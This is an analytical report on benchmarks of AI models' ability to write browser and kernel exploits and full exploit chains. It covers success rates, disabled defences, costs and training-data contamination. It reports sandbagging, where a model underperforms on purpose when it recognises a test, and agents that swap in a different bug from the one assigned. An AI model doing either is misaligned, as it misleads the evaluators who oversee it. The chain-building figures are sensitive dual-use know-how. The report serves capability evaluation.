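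In browser security, a chain usually means the whole route from a web page to control of the operating system, which normally takes several bugs. In the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview once wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

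### Where each test starts and stops

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Anthropic's Firefox test all run the script engine in a command shell, a small program that runs scripts without the rest of the browser. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox's shell because it makes exploits easy to verify. None of the shells has a process sandbox. Cheng and colleagues compare code execution in V8 to taking control of one browser tab.

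Lee and Brumley describe their set-up as the configuration found in real life, and they leave on the defences of an ordinary V8 release. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that the test is not a full Chrome renderer, the sandboxed process that runs a page's scripts. Irregular, an outside evaluator, also simplified its test by turning off the content sandbox of a common browser. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model found a bug in the browser's engine and used it to run its own code, but says that a complete attack would need a further exploit to escape the sandbox.

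The kernel tests don't involve a browser. ExploitGym's kernel tasks come closest to the last part of a full chain, because the agent's program runs in a sandbox that limits its rights. To read the secret, the program has to break out through the kernel. But that sandbox is a general-purpose tool from Google, and its rules differ from those of a browser.

| Test | Where the attack starts | What full success gives | What a whole chain would still need |
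|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Firefox | A script in the engine's shell | Code execution in the engine's process | Escape from the process sandbox, then control of the system |
| ExploitBench | A script in V8's shell, heap sandbox on | The same | The same |
| ExploitGym, V8 tasks | A script in V8's shell, heap sandbox off by default | The same | The same, plus the heap sandbox in the default setting |
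| Anthropic, Windows | A program run by an ordinary user | Full system privileges | A way in through the browser and out of its sandbox |
| ExploitGym, kernel tasks | A program in a general-purpose sandbox | Control at kernel level | A way in through the browser |
| KEX-bench | A program on the machine | One kernel primitive | The rest of the kernel exploit, and a way in |
| K-REPRO | A program on the machine | A kernel crash | The whole kernel exploit, and a way in |

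Jang and colleagues say that KEX-bench measures only the primitives that make chains possible, not full compromise. Cheng and colleagues are less careful when they conclude, after presenting the ExploitBench and ExploitGym results, that Mythos Preview can build "full end-to-end exploits" on the world's most widely used software. The two benchmarks support this only if "end-to-end" means from one bug to code execution.

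### ExploitGym with its defences off and on

ExploitGym is the only one of these tests that covers ordinary programs, a browser engine and a kernel under the same rules, so it best shows how one model performs on different links of a chain. Wang and colleagues drew the 520 tasks in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. For the browser engine, V8, they began with 403 candidate bugs and kept the 185 they could reproduce.

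The main defences were off in the standard two-hour runs. For ordinary programs, those defences are random memory addresses and stack canaries, secret values that show when an attack has overwritten the program's working memory. For V8, they are random addresses and the heap sandbox. For the Linux kernel, they are random addresses and a restriction on user namespaces. User namespaces give an ordinary user administrator-like rights inside a closed-off environment, which exposes more kernel code to attack.

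Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and re-ran the tasks each model had solved. In each cell of the table, the first number is with defences off and the second is with defences on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
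| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models, added together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

Mythos Preview lost 71 per cent of its successes between the first setting and the second, and GPT-5.5 lost 82 per cent. Mythos Preview kept almost half of its V8 exploits, while GPT-5.5 kept only one in nine. On the kernel, GPT-5.5 had more successes in both settings, 22 to 12 in the first and 8 to 3 in the second. A test that used one model for the whole chain would therefore understate what an attacker could do by using each model for the link it handles better.

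The re-run makes the defences look stronger than they are, for two reasons. First, agents often fail on a task they solved before, so some of the lost successes would have disappeared on a second attempt even with the defences off. Wang and colleagues report no such repeat, so the number is unknown. Second, they did not try the defences on tasks that a model had failed, some of which it might have solved on another attempt. A full run with defences on would therefore probably give higher figures than 45 and 21.

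The defended kernel setting also restricts user namespaces, so an agent can't exploit a bug that is reachable only through them, no matter how skilled the agent is. The results don't separate this effect from that of address randomization.

The defended setting still leaves out the browser's process sandbox. Wang and colleagues list only address randomisation and the heap sandbox in their V8 settings, although their account of one V8 exploit by GPT-5.4 mentions the process sandbox among the defences they turned back on.

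With V8's heap sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited V8 in 17 of 185 ExploitGym tasks (9 per cent) and 18 of 41 ExploitBench bugs (44 per cent). The difference is partly because ExploitGym includes many shallow crashes and ExploitBench allows three attempts per bug. ExploitGym's time limit may also matter. In the ExploitBench runs where Mythos Preview got past the heap sandbox, it took an average of about two hours and five minutes to gain its first primitive outside it, which is longer than ExploitGym's standard time limit.

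Wang and colleagues state that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions in the ExploitGym runs, while Cheng and colleagues, who ran that model, state that all models had identical prompts. If Wang and colleagues are right, some of Mythos Preview's lead may come from the instructions. All the scores come from models run without their usual safeguards. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88 per cent of them before the agent had used any tools.

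### Longer runs and later scores

In two hours, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, and the other five models solved only 4 tasks that neither of them did. All seven models together therefore solved 157 + 120 − 91 + 4 = 190 tasks. The six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the total to 239, adding 49 tasks. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from the extra time, so Mythos Preview solved nearly all of the 49. Some of those successes may be due more to a second attempt than to the extra four hours.

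OpenAI reported higher scores in September 2026: 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5. By comparison, Mythos Preview's 157 tasks are 17.5 per cent of the full 898, and GPT-5.5's 120 are 13.4 per cent. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, Astra solved about 381, so at least that many are solvable. All the earlier models together had solved 239.

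The comparison holds only if the time limit, defences and scoring were the same as in May. Scoring alone could make a large difference. If the later figures count every captured secret, including those that agents reached through a different bug, they should be compared with Mythos Preview's total of 226 tasks, or 25 per cent. Astra would still be well ahead.

### Multiplying the links

It is tempting to estimate a model's chance of building a whole chain by combining its scores on the parts. Suppose that an attacker needs one engine bug and one kernel bug, and take Mythos Preview's results of 18 out of 41 V8 bugs and 8 out of 21 Windows kernel bugs. If an evaluator assigns one bug of each kind at random, and the two results are independent, the chance that the model exploits both is

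18/41 × 8/21 = 0.439 × 0.381 = 0.167, or about 17 per cent.

A machine that has missed several updates has more than one engine bug and more than one kernel bug, and the attacker needs only one of each to work. With five of each, the chance that at least one engine bug works is 1 − (23/41)⁵ = 0.944, and the chance that at least one kernel bug works is 1 − (13/21)⁵ = 0.909. The chance of having both is 0.944 × 0.909, or about 86 per cent.

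Three attempts at all ten bugs would cost only about $6,800, at the model's average of about $204 per attempt on V8 and $250 on Windows.

Neither percentage is a forecast, partly because the rates used to calculate them come from small sets of bugs and are uncertain. The V8 result is compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 59 per cent, and the Windows result with one of about 21 to 59 per cent. Using the lowest rate for both would reduce the 17 per cent figure to 6 per cent, and using the highest would raise it to 35 per cent.

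The choice of test matters even more. With defences on, the same model solved 17 of 185 V8 tasks and 3 of 193 kernel tasks in ExploitGym. Multiplying those two rates gives 0.14 per cent, less than a hundredth of the first estimate. ExploitGym is the harder test, partly because it allows only one attempt and many of its bugs may not be exploitable. But a real machine also has bugs that nobody can exploit, so it isn't obvious which rate is closer to what an attacker would face.

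The 86 per cent figure also depends on the five bugs being independent. An agent's success varies with the type of bug, and bugs fixed at the same time may be of the same type. If all five engine bugs were hard compiler bugs, an agent that failed on one would probably fail on the rest. In the extreme case, where the agent exploits either all the bugs of each kind or none of them, having five to choose from adds nothing and the chance stays at 17 per cent.

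### Bugs that never met

A chain works only if all its bugs exist on the same machine at the same time. Lee and Brumley built V8 as it was just before each fix, so their 41 bugs come from many versions of the engine. They also ran V8 on Linux, but the calculation combines the V8 exploits with 8 kernel exploits for Windows. An agent would have to adapt a V8 exploit to Windows before joining the two, because exploits depend on details of the system they run on.

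Anthropic's Firefox bugs would make a better match. Fifteen of the 18 were still present in Firefox 147, the release before the one that fixed them. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 18, so at least 5 of its exploits targeted bugs in that version. The Windows bugs were fixed in the January and February 2026 updates. A computer that still had Firefox 147 in late February and had installed neither Windows update would probably have had most of both sets. The operating systems would still differ, because Xiao and colleagues' agents worked on the Firefox bugs in Linux.

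The kernel rate also assumes that the attacker can reach the bug. Xiao and colleagues' agents ran their code as an ordinary user, who can ask the kernel to do many things that a sandboxed browser process can't, so some of the 8 Windows bugs may be out of reach from inside a browser. An attacker who has no kernel bug that the sandboxed process can reach needs another exploit, normally against the more privileged part of the browser. None of these tests measures that stage. If it succeeded 40 per cent of the time, for example, the chance for one assigned bug at each stage would fall from 17 to about 7 per cent.

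### Whole chains built from unknown bugs

Evidence that models can escape a browser's process sandbox comes mainly from exercises in which the agent looks for bugs itself. In the open-ended test described in OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol searched widely used, hardened software for several days while people supervised and redirected the work. OpenAI says the model found bugs and exploitation primitives in its Chromium and Firefox evaluations but did not produce a working full chain on its own.

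OpenAI's system card attributes the failure more to GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement than to the breadth of its search. The model had trouble deciding which leads deserved more work, turning crashes into primitives, and recognising bugs that could only crash the program. It scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, so a high score on known engine bugs didn't mean it could build a whole chain. The failure doesn't show that the sandbox stage was the obstacle, because the model also had to find the bugs and choose among them.

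Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded. In expert-led assessments, OpenAI says, the model found previously unknown bugs in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that started when the browser opened an HTML file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. As a separate result, OpenAI reports that Astra combined several bugs in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user to root, the account with full control.

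These demonstrations show that a model can complete the missing stage. They can't be combined with the scores on patched bugs, because they don't give a success rate and the agent chose its own bugs. Astra's chain in OpenAI's test on newer V8 bugs is a mixed case, because it also used two zero-days. OpenAI is disclosing those two bugs to the maintainers, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

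### A chain from patched bugs, with a person steering

Hacktron, a security company, describes on its blog an attempt to combine already patched bugs into a longer attack. One of its researchers directed Claude, mostly Opus 4.6, at the copy of Chrome inside a desktop chat application. That copy was nine major versions out of date, which solved the problem of finding bugs that exist in the same version. The application had no process sandbox around its main window, so the attack needed two bugs instead of the three that Hacktron says a sandboxed application would require.

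The attempt succeeded after a week, when the exploit launched the computer's calculator, a conventional and harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs. Claude went through 22 sessions and 27 failed approaches. The attempt cost $2,283 in model fees and took about 20 hours of the researcher's time.

The researcher says that he never used the debugger himself and did not teach the model how to exploit anything. He stopped sessions that were going in circles and suggested more promising directions. He also made the important decisions about which bugs to pursue. When Claude kept choosing bugs that led nowhere, he picked one that he judged workable based on Claude's earlier exploration, and he chose the second bug too. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol lacking in this kind of judgement.

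In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks working alone and none of them with defences on. Hacktron's result suggests such scores can understate what a skilled person could do with the same model. Hacktron also spent about a hundred times the model's average cost per ExploitGym task, which explains part of the difference. Its result is a single success that the company chose to publish, by a team that had already exploited the same application in earlier research, so it doesn't show how often the approach would work. Hacktron did not attempt the sandboxed applications. Its researcher writes that the work is possible in theory but that he ran out of patience with guiding the model.

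### What a whole-chain test would need

An n-day test of a whole chain would have to use one browser release and one operating system build that together contain every bug in the chain. At least one bug would have to allow an escape from the process sandbox, and the existing engine and kernel sets were not built to include such bugs. Evaluators would also need to know that a solution exists, because otherwise a score of zero could mean either that the agent lacks the skill or that the bugs can't be combined. The surest way to know is for a person to build the chain first.

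The agent would attack the full browser as users receive it, with every sandbox on, starting when the browser opens a page. A grader could place one random secret outside the sandbox, where only a successful escape could reach it, and another that only someone with full system privileges could read.

Giving credit for each stage would matter more here than in a test of one bug. If a test had 20 chains and an agent passed the engine stage on 44 per cent of them, as Mythos Preview did on V8, it would reach the sandbox stage about nine times. If it then passed that stage 40 per cent of the time, it would reach the kernel stage only three or four times, too few to show how good it is at kernel exploits. Evaluators could avoid this by also running each stage separately and giving the agent a working result from the previous stage. Anthropic did something similar when it started the second half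 of its Firefox test from a confirmed PoC.

The grader would also have to check that the agent used the assigned bugs, because a model that can find its own bugs may replace the hardest one. Evaluators can do this by extending the usual comparison between an old and a fixed build. For a chain of three bugs, they would prepare three extra versions of the system, each with only one of the bugs fixed. A chain that uses all three bugs should fail on all three versions. If it still works on one, the agent must have found a way to do without the bug fixed in that version.

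Finally, the time limit would have to be generous, since Mythos Preview's slowest Windows exploit alone took 5.7 hours.

OpenAI's set of 20 newer V8 bugs meets some of these conditions, but it gives credit only for code execution, so its scores don't show at which stage an agent stopped.

### Reliability and deployment

A working exploit chain still needs more work to become a working attack. Lee and Brumley note that ExploitBench does not grade reliability or weaponisation. Reliability is whether the exploit still works when the attacker is unsure of the exact software version or when the program's memory is arranged differently from the test machine's. Weaponisation is turning a demonstration into something an attacker can use, which includes adding a useful payload, avoiding security software and keeping access afterwards. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as the success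 rate of real attacks.

Reliability matters more as a chain gets longer, because every link has to work in the same attempt. Three exploits that each work 90 per cent of the time will all work in the same attempt only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Graders usually let an agent submit again after a failure, but a real attacker may get only one attempt. Cheng and colleagues make this point when explaining why stability is so important for exploits that people buy and sell. A failed kernel exploit can also crash the target machine, which ends the attempt and may alert the owner.

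The tests also leave out choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Xiao and colleagues argue that building the exploit has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise, so automating it removes the main obstacle. That may be right for many targets, but their tests don't measure how long the other steps take. Delivery can require another vulnerability. To use Hacktron's exploit against someone, an attacker would also have needed a flaw in the chat service's own website, and Hacktron left that part undone.

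## Could public write-ups inflate the scores?

A test is contaminated when its answers, or material close to them, are in the model's training data or available to the agent during the test. Tests on patched bugs are prone to this because, once a bug is fixed, security researchers often publish detailed accounts of how they exploited it. Google's kernelCTF programme, which supplied K-REPRO's 100 Linux bugs, has released write-ups and exploit code for many of them.

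Whether public write-ups inflate a score depends on what the agent takes from them and what the score is meant to measure. The table is for an evaluator who wants to know how well an agent would do with a patch released today, before anyone has published anything else about the bug.

| What the agent uses | Effect on the score | Would a human expert use it? |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised exploit for the same bug | Invalidates it, because a new patch has no published exploit to remember | Only for an old bug, by downloading the exploit |
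| A memorised description of the same bug | Inflates it, because the agent doesn't have to work out the cause from the patch | Only for an old bug, by reading the description |
| Technique learned from write-ups of other bugs | None, because the agent can also use it on a new patch | Yes, on every bug |
| An answer found during the test, online or on the test machine | Invalidates it | Only for an old bug, by searching for it |

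Human specialists learn techniques by reading other people's exploits, so an agent's use of techniques learned that way should count towards its score. Lee and Brumley report that their agents relied mainly on such techniques. In the more reliable runs, the agents read the diff, worked out which type or rule it affected, and built primitives around that instead of reproducing a known PoC. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run.

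A memorised description of a bug can raise a model's score even if the model remembers no code. K-REPRO's agents failed on the hardest bugs mostly because they misunderstood the cause. An agent that had read a correct explanation would not have to work out the cause itself, so its score would overstate what it could do with a new patch.

An evaluator may want to know how much danger an agent poses to machines that are a year behind on updates. In that case, recalling a published exploit counts as a real ability, but it adds little danger because an attacker could download the same exploit.

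### Fresh secrets and blocked networks

Replaying a fixed answer fails when the grader changes its secrets and memory addresses on every run. Jang and colleagues checked this by resubmitting solutions made for the targets that existed before a machine restart. All six runs failed because the restart had changed the targets.

Changing the memory layout breaks an exploit with addresses copied from a write-up, but not one that works out the addresses while it runs, as a good exploit does. Lee and Brumley's argument that their grader does not reward memorisation therefore holds only for copied addresses. Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 bug, and the exploit must capture a secret from Google's own servers. Lee and Brumley say that every bug in their set qualifies for this reward. An agent that remembered such an exploit would mainly have to adapt it to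 ExploitBench's checks, and fresh secrets wouldn't stop it.

Mythos Preview's unusually reliable V8 exploit is unlikely to have come from a published one. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no public information existed on the model's approach. But other exploits for the bug were public, so the model may still have known its cause.

ExploitBench also tells models that they have no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore anything they think they know about one. This doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and it may make recall harder to detect, because a model that obeys won't mention in its transcript that it recognises the bug. The same instructions include the bug's identifier, which is often the public catalogue number that write-ups use.

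Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up a write-up if the isolation holds, which it did not in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Pu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues cut off internet access, and Jang and colleagues disabled the agent programs' own web search. Neither measure affects what a model learned in training.

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues ask their model judges to reject any exploit that reproduces a known public one. A judge can catch an agent that looks up an exploit, but a model writing from memory may leave no trace in the transcript. The researchers tested whether the judges could tell the assigned bug from other bugs, which doesn't show how well they detect recalled exploits.

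### Bugs without a public exploit

ExploitGym mostly uses bugs with no known exploit, which protects against memorised exploits better than fresh secrets do. But the patches are public, and so are many of the bug reports and developers' discussions. ExploitGym withholds the patch by default, so a model that saw it in training has information the test is meant to exclude. A memorised description helps less in ExploitGym than in the other tests, because the agent already receives a description and a PoC.

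Some of ExploitGym's kernel bugs come with published exploits and detailed write-ups because they are from kernelCTF. The rest are from syzbot, Google's automated kernel-testing service. If agents did better on the kernelCTF bugs, that would not prove that they remembered the write-ups. The kernelCTF bugs are known to be exploitable, and some of the syzbot bugs may not be, so agents should do better on the kernelCTF bugs even if they have read nothing about them.

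KEX-bench gives a rough idea of how much a remembered PoC could help. Supplying one roughly tripled the success rate across all pairings of model and agent program, and raised the strongest pairing's score from 15 of the 45 tasks to 31. A strong agent that remembered every PoC perfectly could therefore double its score, though the strongest pairing still failed 14 tasks with the PoCs supplied. Remembering a complete exploit could help even more, because it would also cover the steps after the crash.

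### Scores before and after the cutoff

A more direct test is to compare a model's scores on bugs that became public before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its main training data contains little or nothing. If memorised write-ups explain much of the score, it should be lower for the later bugs.

Pu and colleagues made this comparison for K-REPRO, whose two models both have a cutoff of 30 September 2024.

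| Set-up | Triggered, fixed before the cutoff (58 bugs) | Triggered, fixed after the cutoff (42 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 34 (59%) | 22 (52%) |
| Weaker | 28 (48%) | 19 (45%) |

The researchers write that success rates stayed above 50 per cent even on bugs reported after the cutoff, but this is true only of the stronger set-up. They also checked whether the later bugs were harder than the earlier ones. Bugs that depend on timing made up 24 per cent of both groups, and the mix of memory errors was similar.

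Neither fall is statistically significant, and Pu and colleagues conclude that success doesn't depend on the cutoff. Their data are too imprecise to show this. The stronger set-up's score fell by 6 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of about 14 points to a fall of about 26, so the result is compatible with no contamination or a large amount of it.

First-try successes provide a second check, since an agent that had memorised a PoC would often get it right immediately. Of the two set-ups' 16 first-try successes, 6 (38 per cent) were on bugs fixed after the cutoff, almost the same share as among all their successes (41 of 103, or 40 per cent). This suggests that memorised PoCs did not contribute much. But K-REPRO requires only a crash, and a write-up may help more with the steps from a crash to control.

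Anthropic's Windows test provides the best evidence on complete exploits, because all 21 bugs postdate the training cutoffs of every model tested. Mythos Preview's eight successes therefore can't have come from write-ups in its main training data.

Xiao and colleagues do not say that their 18 Firefox bugs were disclosed after the models' cutoffs, as they do for the Windows bugs, but Axios describes both sets that way. The dates suggest that Axios is right about most of the Firefox bugs. The Windows patches start with Microsoft's release on 13 January 2026, so the models' cutoffs must be earlier than that. Mozilla released the repaired versions of Firefox on 24 February and 24 March, by which time the fixes had been public for a median of 19 days. A fix published before 13 January would have been public for at least six weeks by then. The median rules that out for at least half of the 18 bugs.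 Probably few or none of the fixes are that old, but Xiao and colleagues give only the median.

KEX-bench has too few recent bugs to compare scores from before and after the models' cutoffs. Only three of its 40 bugs postdate any model's cutoff, and only one postdates those of the strongest models. Jang and colleagues list these bugs but decline to calculate a combined score for them. Counting each pairing of model and agent program separately, there are 16 attempts on post-cutoff bugs in each setting. Thirteen of these are on Windows, where agents rarely succeeded on bugs of any age. At the average success rates without a proof of concept, 13 Windows attempts and 3 Linux attempts would score about 3 per cent, against 7 per cent for the whole test. A combined score would therefore be about half the overall score even if no model had memorised anything.

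### The older bugs in ExploitBench

Nine of Mythos Preview's 18 full successes were on the group of older bugs. Lee and Brumley do not state how many of the 41 bugs are in this group, so the model's success rate on it can't be calculated. If the group contains about half of the bugs, the model did about equally well on old and new ones. If it contains fewer, the model did better on the old ones.

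Solve rates for older and newer bugs can be estimated from one chart, which divides 1,008 runs among WebAssembly bugs, compiler bugs, other JavaScript bugs and an unexplained remainder. The remainder is 321 runs, or about 13 of the 41 bugs. If it is the older group, Mythos Preview solved 9 of 13 older bugs (69 per cent) and 9 of 28 newer ones (32 per cent). A gap of that size would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

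Memorisation would explain such a gap, but so would the way the bugs were chosen. Researchers have had longer to publish exploits for the older bugs, so more of those bugs may be known to be exploitable. Splitting the bugs by age also can't replace comparing bugs from before and after Mythos Preview's cutoff, because many of ExploitBench's newer bugs may predate that cutoff too. Cheng and colleagues give 1 January 2026 as the latest cutoff among the models in another of their tests, which included Mythos Preview.

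Contamination in ExploitBench is therefore plausible but unproven. The strongest evidence for it is that GPT-6 Astra recalled a 2024 bug and exploited it instead of the bug it was assigned. Mythos Preview also succeeded on the later Windows bugs, so memory probably doesn't explain all of its V8 results, but this doesn't show how much of the 44 per cent memory does explain.

### Why the cutoff is not a clean line

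Developers keep training a model after assembling its main training data, and they may use newer material. Lee and Brumley note that developers increasingly use tests like theirs as a source of rewards in training. They designed ExploitBench's environments to work for both training and evaluation, and they do not hold any bugs back. A developer could therefore train a model on the same 41 bugs later used to evaluate it, and readers could not tell this from the stated cutoff.

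Some developers give only the month of a model's cutoff, so Jang and colleagues left out bugs published in that month. They found no documented cutoff for one model, Kimi K2.5.

The studies also date bugs differently. Jang and colleagues use the day a bug's entry appeared in the public vulnerability catalogue. Fixes to open-source software are often public before that, so a bug can count as new even though the model has already seen its patch. Pu and colleagues use the day the developer submitted the fix. KernelCTF write-ups appear only after a grace period, so a bug fixed in summer 2024 counts as old even though its write-up may have come out after the September cutoff. Some bugs in the earlier group were therefore probably as unfamiliar to the models as those in the later group, which would make the effect of contamination look smaller than it is.

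New bugs may also closely resemble old ones. KEX-bench includes two 2023 Linux bugs with the same type of memory error in neighbouring parts of the network code, so a model that had read about one would already know much of what it needed for the other. The only bug in the set that postdates the strongest models' cutoffs is in a Windows networking driver, and two earlier bugs in the set are in the same driver. In K-REPRO, 34 of the 100 bugs are in the part of Linux that filters network traffic. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents did about equally well across the kernel because every part tested has attracted many attacks and has plenty of public documentation.

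Knowledge of similar earlier bugs counts as technique, because a human specialist would notice the resemblance too, and many real patches fix bugs like earlier ones. But even an uncontaminated score on new bugs is weaker evidence of how well a model would handle unfamiliar kinds of bugs.

### How much 21 bugs can show

Using only recent bugs reduces contamination but leaves small samples. Mythos Preview gained full privileges through 8 of 21 Windows bugs, or 38 per cent. If those bugs are a random sample of similar ones, the Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with the result:

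(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.381), *n* is the number of bugs (21), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The centre of the interval is (0.381 + 0.091) ÷ 1.183 = 0.399. The margin on each side is 1.96 × √(0.0112 + 0.0022) ÷ 1.183 = 0.192. So the true rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 59 per cent.

More attempts at the same bugs would not narrow this range much. Xiao and colleagues made 63 attempts, but they tested only 21 bugs. Adding the Firefox results gives 16 successes on 39 bugs and an interval of 27 to 57 per cent, but the combined figure averages over two different tasks.

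The lower end of the interval is well above zero, so the test shows that the model can exploit bugs it has not read about. It can't show how much contamination inflates the scores on older bugs. Suppose the model had also tried 21 older Windows bugs and succeeded on 12, or 57 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference of 19 percentage points would run from −11 to +49 points, so the difference would not be strong evidence of memorisation.

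An evaluator would need almost 100 bugs on each side of the cutoff to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall in score from 60 to 40 per cent. K-REPRO has 58 bugs on one side and 42 on the other, which gives the same chance of detecting a fall only if it is about 28 points or larger. Neither Anthropic's tests nor KEX-bench has close to 100 bugs on each side.

### A new set every month

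Jang and colleagues mention rolling coverage of post-cutoff bugs as a possible extension of KEX-bench. Evaluators would build a new set from each month's patches, run the current models on it, and retire older sets as new models' training data came to cover them. They could automate much of this work for open-source software. ExploitBench has a script that takes a bug's identifier, finds the vulnerable and fixed versions, and builds the test environment, while K-REPRO needs only the fixing commit. Windows would take more work, and Jang and colleagues built all 45 of their tasks by hand.

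Anthropic has done something similar for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money on a blockchain. For a May 2026 update of its test SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues used only 12 exploits, all reported after the cutoff of every model they tested. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. Attackers had already exploited these contracts, so the evaluators knew that every task had a solution, which they would not normally know about a browser or kernel bug patched last month. With only 12 tasks, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76 per cent.

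Monthly sets of browser or kernel bugs would be about as small. Anthropic's 21 Windows bugs came from two months of patches, or about ten a month. If a model solved 4 of 10, the interval for its success rate would run from 17 to 69 per cent. Collecting 100 bugs at that pace would take about ten months, and by then newer models might have been trained on write-ups of the earliest ones.

The sets would also go out of date quickly. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, and by September OpenAI was warning that contamination might have inflated Astra's perfect score. Waiting before using newly published fixes shortens the useful period further. Xiao and colleagues used only Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. With the same wait, an evaluator testing a model with a 1 January cutoff at the end of May could use only bugs fixed in January and February.

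The sets would also vary in difficulty from month to month. K-REPRO's stronger set-up triggered 29 per cent of the timing-dependent bugs and 64 per cent of the others. If timing-dependent bugs made up a tenth of one month's set and half of the next, the same agent's expected score would fall from 61 to 47 per cent. Someone reading only the two scores might conclude that the agent had got worse, or that the first set was contaminated.

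Evaluators could correct for this by running the same older model on every new set and reporting how far ahead of it the newer models are. This works only if the older model succeeds often enough to show which months were harder. Opus 4.8 didn't gain full privileges with any of Anthropic's 21 Windows bugs, so it would have scored zero in both easy and hard months. Its crash count, 15 of 21, would be a more useful reference, as would a scale like ExploitBench's that gives credit for intermediate steps.

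## Does success on n-days predict success on zero-days?

A model that can rebuild exploits from patches could probably also exploit an unknown bug if it or someone else found one. Its score on patched bugs is much weaker evidence about whether it could find the bug itself. A low score gives little reassurance, because a model can fail the test for reasons that would not stop it in a real attack.

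### What a patch gives away

A security patch shows that there is a bug to trigger. An agent searching unfamiliar code without a patch can't tell whether it has overlooked a bug or there is none to find, so it has no clear point at which to stop.

The patch also shows where the bug is. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can trigger 1,507 known bugs from 188 open-source projects. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, and the median patch changes 7 lines.

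Those few changed lines usually show what is wrong as well.

Finally, a patch often shows that the bug matters, because the vendor labels it a security fix and rates its severity. This hint is the least reliable. Xiao and colleagues report that in Anthropic's Windows test, Mythos Preview crashed the system through 13 of the 14 bugs that Microsoft thought less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but only 5 of the 7 that it considered more dangerous.

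### Finding, judging and exploiting

Without a patch, an attacker has to find a bug, judge whether it is worth pursuing, and exploit it. Exercises based on patched bugs test some of these stages more thoroughly than others.

| Stage | Work on an unknown bug | What a test on patched bugs measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Search the program for a flaw and build an input that triggers it | Building the input, with the location already known |
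| Judging | Decide which flaws are real, within an attacker's reach and worth more effort | Very little, because the evaluators chose the bug |
| Exploiting | Turn the trigger into primitives, get past the mitigations and take control | Most of the work, for one bug at a time |

A model can be expected to produce roughly *f* × *j* × *e* working exploits, where *f* is the number of usable bugs it finds, *j* is the share of those bugs it pursues, and *e* is its chance of exploiting a bug it pursues. A test on patched bugs estimates only *e*.

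Suppose one model finds two usable bugs a month, pursues both, and exploits half of those it pursues. It produces one exploit a month. Another model finds 20, pursues half of them, and exploits a fifth of those it pursues, so it produces two. A test on patched bugs would rank the first model well ahead.

The value of *e* may also differ between patched and unknown bugs. Unknown bugs could be harder because people have missed them. Wang, Shi and colleagues traced nine unknown bugs that their agents had found by accident, and the bugs had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. But an agent that looks for its own bugs can drop the hard ones, which an agent with an assigned bug can't do.

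### If a model fails on patched bugs

A developer may want to argue that a model is safe because it failed a test on patched bugs. The argument needs all of these premises:

1. Exploiting an unknown bug takes every skill that the test requires, and more.
2. The test drew out the model's full ability.
3. The assigned bugs were no harder than the ones the model would choose for itself.
4. The model failed on nearly all of them.

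If all four claims hold, the model would rarely succeed on unknown bugs. The claim that unknown bugs take more skill is close to true, although a patch occasionally misleads an agent, as one did in K-REPRO.

The claim about full ability is much harder to defend. In CyberGym, OpenAI's GPT-5 triggered 7.7 per cent of a 300-bug sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0 per cent with high reasoning. Wang, Shi and colleagues also ran the older GPT-4.1 in four agent programs. Each scored between 7.2 and 9.4 per cent, but together they triggered 18.4 per cent, so any one program missed about half of the bugs the model could trigger. Another model, o4-mini, often stopped to ask a user for confirmation and scored 2.5 per cent.

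A model could also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, calls this sandbagging. If OpenAI can't overcome the sandbagging, the framework tells evaluators to use a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability instead of its measured score.

Assigned bugs are also likely to be harder than chosen ones. GPT-4.1 triggered 43.5 per cent of the CyberGym bugs whose reference PoC was shorter than 10 bytes, but only about 3 to 6 per cent of those that needed more than 100 bytes. An agent free to choose could spend its time on easier bugs, much as ExploitGym's agents often left their assigned bug for a more useful one nearby.

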